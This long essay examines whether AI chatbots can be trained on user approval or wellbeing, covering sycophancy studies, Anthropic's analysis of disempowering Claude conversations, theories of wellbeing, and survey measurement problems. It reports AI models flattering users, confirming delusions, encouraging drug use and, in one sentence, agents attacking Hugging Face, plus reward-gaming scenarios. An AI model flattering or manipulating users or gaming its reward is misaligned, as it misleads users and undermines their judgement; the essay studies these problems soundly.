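The GPT-4o update agreed with users so crudely that they noticed. Most chatbots also seem to agree with users often, in more ordinary ways that are harder to spot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For example, if people approved of 40 out of 100 actions, the models would approve of about 60. The pattern held even when users described deceiving others or breaking the law.

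The Decoder describes a case in which someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top-voted reply on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said it wasn't wrong, praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The researchers also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. A single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in reply, points out that they also trusted the AI more and became more dependent on it. A company that trains on approval would therefore rate the more harmful model higher.

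The experiments are good evidence of cause and effect because they assigned people to different versions at random. Meta randomised its tests too, but it measured hearts and engagement, not how users meant to treat other people. Cheng and colleagues still mostly measured what people intended to do, and some people are right to refuse to apologise. Reddit commenters may also be a harsh standard, since a friend might have been gentler about the rubbish.

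Ratings also miss any harm to the other person in a quarrel, who doesn't get to rate the chatbot.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The largest study of this in ordinary use is from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could leave someone "situationally disempowered", meaning that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

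Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit their job. Claude might mislead them about their suitability for other roles, which would distort their view of reality. It might lead them to prioritize salary and job titles over the creative work they actually care about, which would distort their value judgement. Or it might draft a cover letter that plays up qualifications they aren't confident in and leaves out what drives them. Sending that letter unchanged would be a distorted action.

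A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to these results. The researchers say that even an ordinary doctor's appointment has this potential, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows, but whether the appointment does any harm depends on the doctor.

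One Claude model screened out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. These are the approximate rates among all the conversations:

| Potential for | A severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
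| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

More than 95% of the automatic ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases. The rates are therefore best treated as rough estimates.

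Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Programming lowers the overall rates, because it made up about 40% of use and caused almost no trouble. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind.

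In the conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, the most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement with what the user already believed. Claude seldom invented facts. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In some severe cases, users offered coincidences as proof that a conspiracy was following them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In the cases of action distortion, Claude often wrote complete messages for users to send to partners and relatives. Users seemed to send them unchanged, then come back to ask what to say next.

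The users mostly asked the model to tell them whether they were wrong or what to do, and they seldom argued with the answer. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, because a model that never flatters can still make too many of a person's decisions.

### How users rated these conversations

To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't just reflect people rating relationship advice more highly than help with a spreadsheet.

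Users rated whole conversations, so the ratings don't prove that they preferred the disempowering part. Nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. But if these answers bothered people at the time, that should have shown up in the ratings.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment. Some users had sent a message Claude wrote and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The share of thumbs-up was well below average in conversations with signs that someone had acted against their values or taken on a judgement that wasn't their own, but it stayed above average when someone had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it.

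The evidence that people change their minds once they see the results is weaker than it looks, because the researchers identified many of the cases of distorted action and judgement from users' expressions of regret. People who say they regret following advice will tend to rate it badly. Someone who sent a message Claude wrote and was delighted with the outcome would not have counted as a case.

The result for false beliefs is more worrying, because those users didn't know anything was wrong and so kept approving. Asking people for a second rating a few weeks later might reveal that they regret sending the text message, but it would do little to reveal the harm to someone who still believes the conspiracy theory.

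Ratings only affect a model if training uses them, so the researchers tested a standard preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. If half the answers to a prompt told the user what to do, and the preference model reliably penalised that, the top-scoring answer would nearly always come from the other half. In practice, choosing the top-scoring answers left the share of disempowering answers roughly unchanged.

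This is better than users' raw ratings would suggest, since the preference model didn't favour such answers. But it didn't penalise them either, so training with it won't remove the habit. The prompts were artificial and the automatic grader was noisy, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often the problem arises in real training.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have been leaving ratings.

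### What approval is still good for

User approval is still useful evidence. A user who asked for a vegetarian recipe and got one with bacon will rightly press thumbs-down. At Meta, hearts and helpfulness generally went together, though the two conflicted when training pushed hard for hearts. User complaints also exposed the GPT-4o problem after OpenAI's own tests had missed it.

Even a weak link between approval and benefit is useful if developers don't rely on it too heavily. If the two have a correlation of 0.3 and both follow a bell curve, picking the best-liked of four answers gives, on average, 30% of the improvement you would get by picking the most beneficial one. But training selects for approval much more strongly than a choice among four answers does, and it can produce replies unlike any in the data that established the link, such as cheerful goodbyes to someone typing gibberish.

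People may also defer to a chatbot knowingly and for good reasons. Someone who hates writing difficult emails may be glad to get a finished one. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, or every lost skill as a loss of power. A driver who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less able to live by their own values. The researchers also allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, in which case a developer who trained the model not to accommodate it would be overruling users about their own lives.

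Severe cases are rare, which is a reason not to panic, but we can't tell from this how many people have been affected. The study looked at single conversations, so one person with a hundred bad conversations counts a hundred times, and someone who slowly comes to rely on Claude over many mild ones may not be counted as severe. Finding out would require studies that follow people over time.

Approval may also miss parts of wellbeing even without flattery. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Marker, Lehman and Schwartz (2026) studied books, which can't adjust themselves to please a reader. They compared the star ratings and positive tone of Goodreads reviews with what the wording suggested about the reader's wellbeing, including meaning, relationships and accomplishment. Ratings and positive tone were only loosely related to most of these, and were more closely related to immediate pleasure than to the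 more lasting kinds of wellbeing. For example, a reader might give a gruelling memoir three stars and write that it got them to ring their father for the first time in years.

The researchers also matched reviews to the text of the books and found that books with more about values and institutions such as religion tended to have reviews that expressed more meaning, with a correlation of 0.35. That doesn't show that the books supplied the meaning, because people who choose religious books may well have found it already. And what someone chooses to write in a review may differ a good deal from how their life is going. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, a service that recommends whatever people rate highly will tend to give them more enjoyment than meaning. Whether that leaves them worse off depends on how much each contributes to a good life.

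## What is wellbeing, and which account of it could a machine be given?

A developer who trains a model to improve people's lives has to decide how much weight to give enjoyment relative to meaning, and comfort relative to truth. That decision depends on what is good for a person in itself, which philosophers have debated for well over two thousand years without settling. Money is useful because of what it buys, whereas friendship may be good for us even if it leads to nothing else.

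Philosophers still mostly group theories of wellbeing into the three families in Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Hedonists think a life goes well when it feels good. Desire theorists think it goes well when people get what they want. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Laukkonen and colleagues add perfectionism, the view that living well means developing human capacities and using them well.

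Each theory gives the developer a different number to increase. Suppose Nina asks an assistant every night whether her relationship will be all right. It probably won't, since her partner has stopped making plans with her and changes the subject when she asks why. A comforting reply helps her sleep, but she needs another by the next evening.

### Feeling good

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, valued pleasures by how intense they are and how long they last. If he was right, the training objective would be total pleasure minus total pain over a whole life, or ∑ hₜ, where hₜ is how good or bad moment t feels.

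A hedonist wouldn't necessarily want the assistant to comfort Nina. Suppose comforting replies give her 200 tolerable days at +1 each, but the relationship ends anyway and 100 miserable days at −5 follow. Her total is −300. If the assistant instead helps her face the problem now, the 100 miserable days come first, but 200 better days at +2 follow, and her total is −100. Honesty is better by 200 points over the full 300 days but worse by 600 over the first 100, so a developer who measured only the first 100 days would train the model to reassure her.

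The developer would need to know how Nina feels for months after the answer, and how she would have felt after a different one. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Tomašev, Ktena and colleagues (2024) point out that no instrument measures pleasure directly, so assistants would have to rely on substitutes such as self-reports or signals from wearable devices. It also isn't obvious what such an instrument would detect. Parfit denies that quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have any feeling in common. He suggests defining pleasures as experiences that people want while they are having them.

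The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a device that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank believing it was real. If only feelings matter, you should plug in. Nozick thought we would refuse, because we want to do things and be a certain sort of person, in contact with a reality that nobody built for us. In 1989 he added a case much closer to Nina's, in which a person's life feels wonderful only because they never detect the deceptions it depends on, including a partner's secret affairs. Few of us would want that life for our children. But a model trained on the hedonist objective would have no reason to tell Nina about an affair she was never going to discover.

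Many philosophers thought the machine refuted hedonism, but experiments described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* make it look less decisive. In a study by Dan Weijers, 84% of participants refused to plug in, but about a third of them had ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine might break. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine, only about half chose reality, and just 13% did if told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison. Perhaps people prefer whatever they have now. Rowland replies that the same bias would favour the machine in De Brigard's version, since the machine is what people have now.

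A cleaner test compares two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in the experience machine. More than 90% of Rowland's participants thought a stranger should choose the real one, but the study didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good. Hedonists can also argue that caring about the truth usually makes people happier, which would explain why we dislike the machine even if only happiness matters.

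Measuring wellbeing by adding up pleasures has odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* compares an 80-year human life with the very long life of a barely conscious oyster. If the human gets 100 points of pleasure a year and the oyster gets 0.01, the oyster's total passes the human's after 800,000 years. Some hedonists accept that the oyster's life would then be better. A model trained on this measure could score well by giving people an enormous number of small comforts and very little else.

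### Getting what you want

Economists turned to desires partly because people's choices are easier to observe than their pleasure. In the simplest version of the desire account, fulfilled desires add to a person's wellbeing and frustrated ones subtract from it, each according to its strength. Developers already have plenty of relevant data from requests, clicks and ratings.

In his main objection to this sum, Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with a powerful desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy. The fulfilled desires soon outweigh your wish never to have become an addict, so the sum implies that whoever addicted you made your life better. An assistant could do something similar to Nina. If her nightly wish for reassurance has a strength of 3, granting it adds 1,095 points in a year. If she also has a wish of strength 50 not to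 depend on a chatbot, frustrating it subtracts only 50.

Parfit would count only global desires, which are desires about a whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. To train on those, a developer would have to ask Nina, preferably during the day rather than at midnight, what kind of relationship she wants and how much she wants to rely on an assistant.

The desires also have to be about her own life. Parfit describes hoping that a sick stranger will recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never learns of it, and his own life is hardly better as a result. If every desire counted, Nina's life would improve whenever her football team won a match she never heard about. Her wish not to be deceived does concern her own life, so a desire theorist can say that a hidden affair harms her even if she never finds out.

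People also want things because they don't know the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan raised as a monk who turns down work as a cook or gardener because he has no idea what either would be like. The usual fix is to count what people would want if they knew the facts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how an AI system might infer this, and perhaps also what people would come to want if they thought harder about their values. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for all of humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition.

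Nobody can observe these hypothetical desires, and asking people about their regrets won't reveal them. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He might never regret either choice, so his lack of regret can't show that he picked the better evening. Nina could also be content in a year whether she stays or leaves. In addition, nobody can yet fulfil a desire she would have only if she were better informed, so the assistant would first have to inform her and then help with whatever she turned out to want.

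Information may not be enough if hardship has shaped what somebody wants. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen warned that people who have been poor or oppressed for long enough may learn to want very little, and then count as satisfied. Nina may ask only that her partner doesn't shout, because nobody has ever treated her better.

An assistant could do the same to Nina's expectations. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people partly form their preferences through interaction, so a score for satisfying those preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that changes what they want. If the assistant persuades Nina that all couples stop talking eventually, her desires become easier to fulfil and the score rises, although nothing at home has improved.

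### Things that are good for you anyway

Even a fully informed person can have strange desires. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who wants only to count blades of grass. A committed desire theorist will accept that counting grass is the best life for her. People who can't believe that often prefer an objective list.

Parfit suggests that the good things on the list might include knowledge, being a good parent and developing one's abilities, and that the bad things might include being deceived or manipulated. The objective would be something like w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …, where each L is the amount of one good in a person's life and each w is its importance. The data would have to cover every item, and somebody would have to choose the weights.

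Parts of an objective list are fairly easy to give a language model. A developer can write "do not deceive the user" into a list of principles and check transcripts for deception without knowing how anyone felt. Tomašev and colleagues think an assistant built to satisfy desires may be easier to direct towards spurious goals than one built around an objective list.

A list theorist and a desire theorist could both object to misleading Nina, but for different reasons. The desire theorist thinks deception is bad for her because she doesn't want it. The list theorist thinks its badness explains why she doesn't want it, and would still count it as a harm if she said she preferred not to know.

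Critics can object that this lets philosophers, or AI companies, impose their own tastes. One reply is to put autonomy on the list, as James Griffin did, so that overriding Nina's choices itself harms her. Another is that knowing what would be good for her doesn't settle whether anyone may push her towards it. A developer would still need a way to decide how much weight to give each item on the list.

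Parfit ends with a compromise in which knowledge or love has little value without any pleasure, and pleasure in many things has no value on its own. That suggests multiplying the two instead of adding them. If Nina's understanding of her situation scores 8 but her willingness to understand it scores 0, the product is 0. The assistant would have to help her become ready for the truth as well as tell her the truth.

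### Abilities and freedoms

Aristotle argued that the good for any creature is to do its characteristic activity well. He thought that activity for humans was reasoning, so the good life consists of reasoning well and acting virtuously. Modern perfectionists such as Thomas Hurka hold that things are good for us when they develop human nature.

The training objective would then be growth in capacities such as courage and judgement. To measure it, a developer would have to follow people over time and see what they can do without the assistant. A perfectionist would have the assistant help Nina prepare for a frank talk with her partner, and would hope that she asks for reassurance less often.

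But she might become braver and wiser and still be miserable. Critics say that Aristotle confused being an admirable person with having a life that is good for oneself. Somebody also has to decide which capacities are worth developing, so the complaint about imposing values applies here too, perhaps more strongly.

The capability approach, which Sen developed with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is more permissive. It focuses on what people are really able to do and be, and leaves them to choose. The objective would be the range of worthwhile options open to Nina, and the data would include her savings, her friendships and whether she has anywhere else to live. The assistant would make sure she could leave but wouldn't urge her to. However, a person with excellent options can still be very unhappy, and someone has to decide which options are worthwhile. Nussbaum published a list of central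 capabilities, while Sen declined to fix one for everybody.

### How far the theories agree

Lehman and Ngo argue in their Gradient essay that developers could start without choosing a theory of wellbeing. Laukkonen and colleagues also prefer not to choose one. They expect the parts of a good life to support one another, as when virtues help people reach meaningful goals, which then bring satisfaction and happiness.

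Nina's case partly bears this out. Followers of each theory would probably want the assistant to do the following:

| Nina's situation | Hedonist | Desire theorist (informed, global) | List theorist | Perfectionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort is only delaying a painful ending | Help her face it | Help her face it | Help her face it | Help her face it |
| Messages she pastes in reveal an affair she would never otherwise notice | Keep quiet if she is happy | Tell her if she wants not to be deceived | Tell her | Tell her |
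| She understands the risks and still wants only comfort | Comfort her if it lasts | Comfort her | Count her avoidance as a cost | Help her build courage |
| She is content because she has never known a kinder relationship | Leave her alone unless she would be happier elsewhere | Find out what she would want if she knew more | Point out what is missing | Help her imagine and try alternatives |

The four theories probably agree in many real conversations, as they do in the first row, and a developer could train on that agreement. Judges applying each of the four theories would compare two replies, and training would reward one over the other only if all the judges preferred it.

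In the other rows, this rule would often give no signal. The model still has to answer Nina, and what it says will depend on the rest of its training, which may include thumbs-up ratings. So if a developer leaves the hard cases out of a wellbeing objective, training on user approval may determine how the model handles them.

People can also agree on what contributes to wellbeing but disagree about how much each part matters. Everyone may accept that sleep and knowledge are both good for Nina without agreeing how many sleepless nights the truth is worth. Lehman and Ngo's own conclusion favors some accounts of wellbeing over others, though it looks neutral. They hold that what ultimately matters is "the psychological experience of humans", which would mean that an affair that never affected Nina's experience didn't matter to her wellbeing.

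Parfit doubted that anyone could defend a theory by saying it goes wrong only in imaginary cases. Developers can use a false theory as long as it gives good advice, but new technology can make imaginary cases real. Hardly anyone used to have a companion that could keep up a comforting fiction every night for years, and an AI assistant can now do that cheaply.

### The danger of a simple goal

AI theorists raised a broader objection to simple objectives long before chatbots. *Complexity of value* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an Arbital article, argues that an AI's goals would have to contain a great deal of information if it had to do the right thing without looking at humans again after it was built. It illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things worth having, which nobody could specify in a page of Python code.

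In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that leaving out even one value could ruin the result. A system with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes "perverse instantiation", in which a system achieves its assigned goal in a way its designers would hate. In his examples, a system told to make people smile paralyses their faces into grins, and one told to make them happy puts electrodes in their brains. A sufficiently powerful system that maximised Bentham's sum might well build Nozick's machine and put everyone in it.

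A longer list of goods doesn't remove the danger. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied systems that care about everything people care about but trade those things off differently. They considered efficient outcomes, where getting more of one good means having less of another, and proved that for any such outcome, even the one people like least, some system of this kind would prefer it to all the others. In their example, a restaurant AI values both serving meals and satisfying customers, yet gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

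The same thing could happen to Nina. Suppose the assistant can give her 10 points of comfort and no understanding, 7 of each, or 10 of understanding and no comfort. With equal weights, the balanced option scores 14 and the other two score 10. If the developer makes comfort count three times as much as understanding, comfort alone scores 30 and the balanced option 28, so the assistant gives her no understanding. Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

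Language models don't fit Yudkowsky's description very well, because they are trained on a vast amount of what people have written about their lives. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, so a model asked to run a paperclip factory won't suggest using people as raw material. This weakens the case for making developers write out a complete theory of the good life. A model can already recognise that comfort, honesty and courage all matter in Nina's situation, and can usually explain why.

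A model that knows what people value may still act against it, as Williams and colleagues' therapist model did when it encouraged drug use. But Bostrom's scenarios involve systems much more powerful than a chatbot choosing its next reply, so they are weak evidence about what Nina's assistant will do tonight. They are more relevant to agents that can act in the world for days to pursue a score, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

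Even a rich account of wellbeing can go out of date. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no fixed statement of human values can stay adequate as AI systems become more capable and the world changes. It doesn't object to writing values down, only to making them hard to revise. Nina's idea of a good relationship may also be quite different a year after her current one ends, and an assistant trained on what she wants now would have to notice the change.

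## Can wellbeing be measured well enough to train on?

Economists have studied people's ratings of their own lives for more than fifty years. By 2023 nearly 90% of countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collected official figures on life satisfaction, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). These figures are informative about large groups, but measuring wellbeing for training is harder because it requires a score for what an AI told one person in one conversation.

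### What the questions ask

The most widely used question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", which people answer from 0 to 10. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends it above all others. If a survey has a minute to spare, the OECD would add how worthwhile people find the things they do and how much pain they have felt in the past week. Other instruments go into more detail:

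| Instrument | What people answer |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | How far they agree, from 1 to 7, with five statements, such as that their life is close to their ideal |
| PERMA Profiler | 23 ratings from 0 to 10, mostly about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment |
| Momentary mood sampling | How they feel right now, whenever a phone prompts them during the day |
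| Global Flourishing Study | Yearly questions on happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning, character, close relationships and financial stability |

A developer who picks one of these measures is partly picking a theory of wellbeing. Mood samples come closest to Bentham's sum of pleasures. A rating of life as a whole fits a desire theory that counts only desires about one's whole life, and the PERMA Profiler is an objective list with unspecified weights. The choice could matter a lot for someone like Nina, because comforting replies might improve her mood samples for months without changing how she rates her life.

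The British government converts life satisfaction into money. Its unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. A programme that raises each participant's rating by 0.2 points is therefore worth £2,600 per person per year. In 2024 prices a WELLBY is worth £15,920, according to Isaac Parkes of the London School of Economics. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper* explains that the bottom of the range fits the value officials already put on a year of healthy life, while the top comes from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction.

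WELLBYs put a model's effects on sleep, money and friendship into one number, which makes them appealing as a training objective. But the sum treats every point of life satisfaction as equally valuable, as What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) explains. Moving someone from 8 to 9 counts as much as moving someone else from 2 to 3. The Treasury also has no standard way to price meaning or daily mood, so these count only if they change how people rate their lives.

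### How far to trust the answers

One person's rating is fairly noisy. When Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked 229 women about their life satisfaction twice, two weeks apart, the two sets of answers had a correlation of only about 0.6. If ratings across the population have a standard deviation of 2 points, a person's two answers will then differ by at least a point more than half the time, even if nothing much has happened. The five-statement Satisfaction with Life Scale is more reliable, with a correlation of 0.82 over two months in the study that introduced it. Averaging across people also reduces the noise, and with 5,000 people the standard error of the average is about 0.03 points.

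People's ratings of their own feelings help predict what they will do. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia. People who gave low ratings to their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move, separate, change jobs or go to hospital by the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted these events better than a set of facts about income, education, work and family.

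The margins were often tiny. For moving house in Britain, the model with the rating explained 17.7% of the variation and the model with the social and economic facts explained 17.3%. Both models also adjusted for each person's usual tendency to move, which may account for much of either figure. The ratings also covered particular parts of life rather than life as a whole. This suggests that AI developers testing career advice should ask people to rate their jobs as well as their lives, since the job rating is likely to change sooner.

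People's ratings of their lives as a whole also predict later outcomes. The OECD reports that life satisfaction, hope and a sense of purpose correlate strongly with later health, education and success at work. Random answers wouldn't produce this pattern, though that doesn't prove that raising somebody's life satisfaction would make them healthier.

How and when people are asked also affects their answers. They tend to give higher ratings by phone than in person, and perhaps lower ones online. The OECD advises putting life-rating questions near the start of a survey, and never straight after a question that could stir up strong feelings. A chatbot that asked Nina to rate her life at the end of a conversation about her partner would go against that advice.

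The OECD also rules out answering on another person's behalf, even within the same household. This is a problem for developers, because having an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) estimate from the transcript how the user's life is going would be much cheaper than asking the user. The judge would have less information about Nina than her flatmate has, and the OECD wouldn't accept even the flatmate's answer.

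### Different people, different scales

The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* sets out two assumptions required to compare wellbeing ratings. Each one-point step must stand for the same change in feeling, and each number must mean the same thing for different people and at different times.

People use rating scales differently. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 online workers questions designed to have the same objective answer for everybody, so that any disagreement would come from how people used the scale. The differences were substantial and correlated with demographics. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied people who use only a few prominent numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Education predicts who does this, and earlier estimates that ignored this habit probably understated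 education's benefits.

If a developer rewarded a model whenever a user reported a high wellbeing score, part of the reward would depend on how generously that user rates. A randomised trial largely avoids this problem, because assigning users to assistants at random should give each group a similar mix of generous and grudging raters.

Randomisation doesn't help if the assistant changes people's standards. Suppose Nina rates her life 7 because she has never known a kinder relationship. An assistant helps her see what she is missing, and she rates the same life 5. A year later she has left the relationship and is much happier, but by her new standard she rates her life 7. The trial would record a drop and then a return to her original rating, with no net gain. An assistant that persuaded her to expect less would raise her rating without improving her life, and training on ratings could teach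 a model to do this.

One of the OECD's optional questions asks people how satisfied they were a year ago, which provides a partial check on whether their standards have changed. If Nina now gives that time a 4 but answered 7 back then, her standards have probably risen, though she may just be misremembering.

### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Even if everybody used the scale in the same way and never changed their standards, ratings would rank people's lives but might not show how much better one life is than another.

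Suppose two users of assistant A rate their lives 3 and 7, and two users of assistant B rate theirs 5 and 6. A's average is 5 and B's is 5.5, so B looks better. But true happiness might grow as the cube of the answer. A's users would then have 27 and 343 units of happiness, an average of 185, and B's would have 125 and 216, an average of 170.5. A would be ahead even though nobody's answer had changed, because cubing stretches the top of the scale and so favours the group with the 7.

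*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that almost any comparison of average happiness has this weakness. A researcher using a three-answer scale can rank two groups without assumptions about how happiness is distributed only if, among other conditions, nobody in the happier group chooses the bottom answer and nobody in the other group chooses the top one, which hardly ever happens in real surveys.

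Researchers therefore usually assume that happiness h follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang replace h with e^(ch), where a larger c stretches the top of the scale more. A group with mean μ and variance σ² then has an average of e^(cμ + c²σ²/2). The exponent multiplies the mean by c but the variance by c², so a larger c favors the more varied group. If group A has the lower mean and the larger variance, its average exceeds B's when c passes 2(μ_B − μ_A)/(σ²_A − σ²_B). For two bell curves with the same means and variances as the four answers above, the ranking would reverse at c = 2(0.5)/(4 − 0.25), or about 0.27. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger variance, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking instead, so the ranking is safe from both kinds of stretching only when the variances are exactly equal.

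Bond and Lang applied this to nine prominent findings, including the dip in happiness in middle age and the effects of marriage and disability, and could reverse all of them. Some reversals took more stretching than others. For example, average happiness in the United States has fallen slightly as incomes have risen. Stretching the bottom of the scale with a c of 0.68 was enough to cancel that trend, but c had to be nearly three times as large before happiness rose with income by a statistically significant amount, even at the lenient 10% level.

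Defenders of the scales reply that most of this stretching is unrealistic. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close the steps are to equal instead of requiring exact equality. To measure this, Kaiser and Lepinteur, in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their lives and then use sliders to space out the numbers from 0 to 10 as they had understood them. They scored each person's spacing by dividing the standard deviation of the ten steps by the largest value it could have. Equal steps score 0, and a scale where one step covers the whole distance scores 1. Among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was about 0.17 after corrections, and roughly 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal.

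On this measure, cubing the answers scores about 0.30, so it bends the scale more than people do on average. Squaring them scores a more typical 0.19 and leaves B ahead, by 30.5 to 29. But B's lead also disappears if the step from 6 to 7 is twice as big as the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5, and that spacing scores only about 0.06. Such irregularities seem to differ from person to person, so they should partly cancel out in a large study.

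Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 papers from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates. Some form of stretching could reverse about 60% of the effects, but plausible stretching could reverse only about 25%. Plausible stretching almost never reversed an effect that was central to its paper and statistically significant at the 5% level. This answers Bond and Lang fairly well for a trial meant only to show whether an assistant makes people better or worse off.

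It is much less reassuring for WELLBYs, which depend on the size of effects. Plausible stretching of the response scale substantially changed how bad unemployment looked relative to a loss of income. An assistant helping someone decide whether to take a worse-paid job now or keep looking would need to know how the two compare, and so would anyone scoring its advice in WELLBYs.

Kaiser and Oswald offer a different kind of support for treating the steps between ratings as equal. In their data, the chance of leaving a home or job fell in a nearly straight line as the satisfaction rating rose. This suggests the scale is evenly spaced if the chance of leaving also falls in a straight line as true satisfaction rises, but nobody can check that assumption.

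Another option is to compare medians, because stretching a scale never changes which of two medians is higher. But comparing medians can't reveal harm to a small minority. If an AI gave harmful advice to just 2% of users, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the median would stay the same.

### Looking for a small effect

Even with a perfect scale, it would be hard to work out what effect the AI had. According to HM Treasury, a third to a half of the differences in wellbeing between people are permanent and probably genetic. Health, relationships and work account for much of the rest. Conversations with a chatbot will usually make a small difference by comparison, and the benefit of an honest answer like the one Nina needs may come only after the survey has closed.

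Statisticians can calculate how many people a trial needs. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations needs about 392 people per group, and one of 0.05 needs about 6,272. The number grows quickly because halving the effect quadruples the sample.

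An effect of 0.05 standard deviations may still be worth having. If the standard deviation of life satisfaction is 2 points, the effect is a tenth of a point, which is worth £1,300 per person under the Treasury's formula if it lasts a year. Across a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users, that would add up to an enormous benefit or harm, depending on the effect's direction.

Researchers can somewhat reduce the number of people they need by also asking everyone for a rating at the start. If the first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first removes 36% of the variance in the last, and about 4,000 people per group are enough.

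But a trial of that size compares only one whole system with one alternative, while training requires knowing which answers helped. Suppose the improvement of 0.05 standard deviations comes from 1,000 answers over a year, each contributing equally. Each answer then has an effect of 0.00005 standard deviations, and a trial of one answer would need about 6.3 billion people in each group, which is more people in total than are alive. Some answers matter far more than others, and a much smaller trial might detect the effect of a reply that stops someone from lending away their savings. But developers rarely know in advance which replies will matter most.

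The Treasury has almost no confidence in very small trials of fairly trivial interventions that use error-prone measures. It is also wary of estimating how a minor change, such as a few more trips to the cinema, affects people's ratings of their life as a whole. Most conversations with a chatbot are probably minor in this way, unlike major events such as losing a job.

### People who don't reply, and the cost of asking them

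Many users will ignore a survey that arrives six months after a conversation. If half of users ignore it, a trial that needs 6,272 answers per group has to recruit 12,544 people per group. Even then, the results could be biased, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

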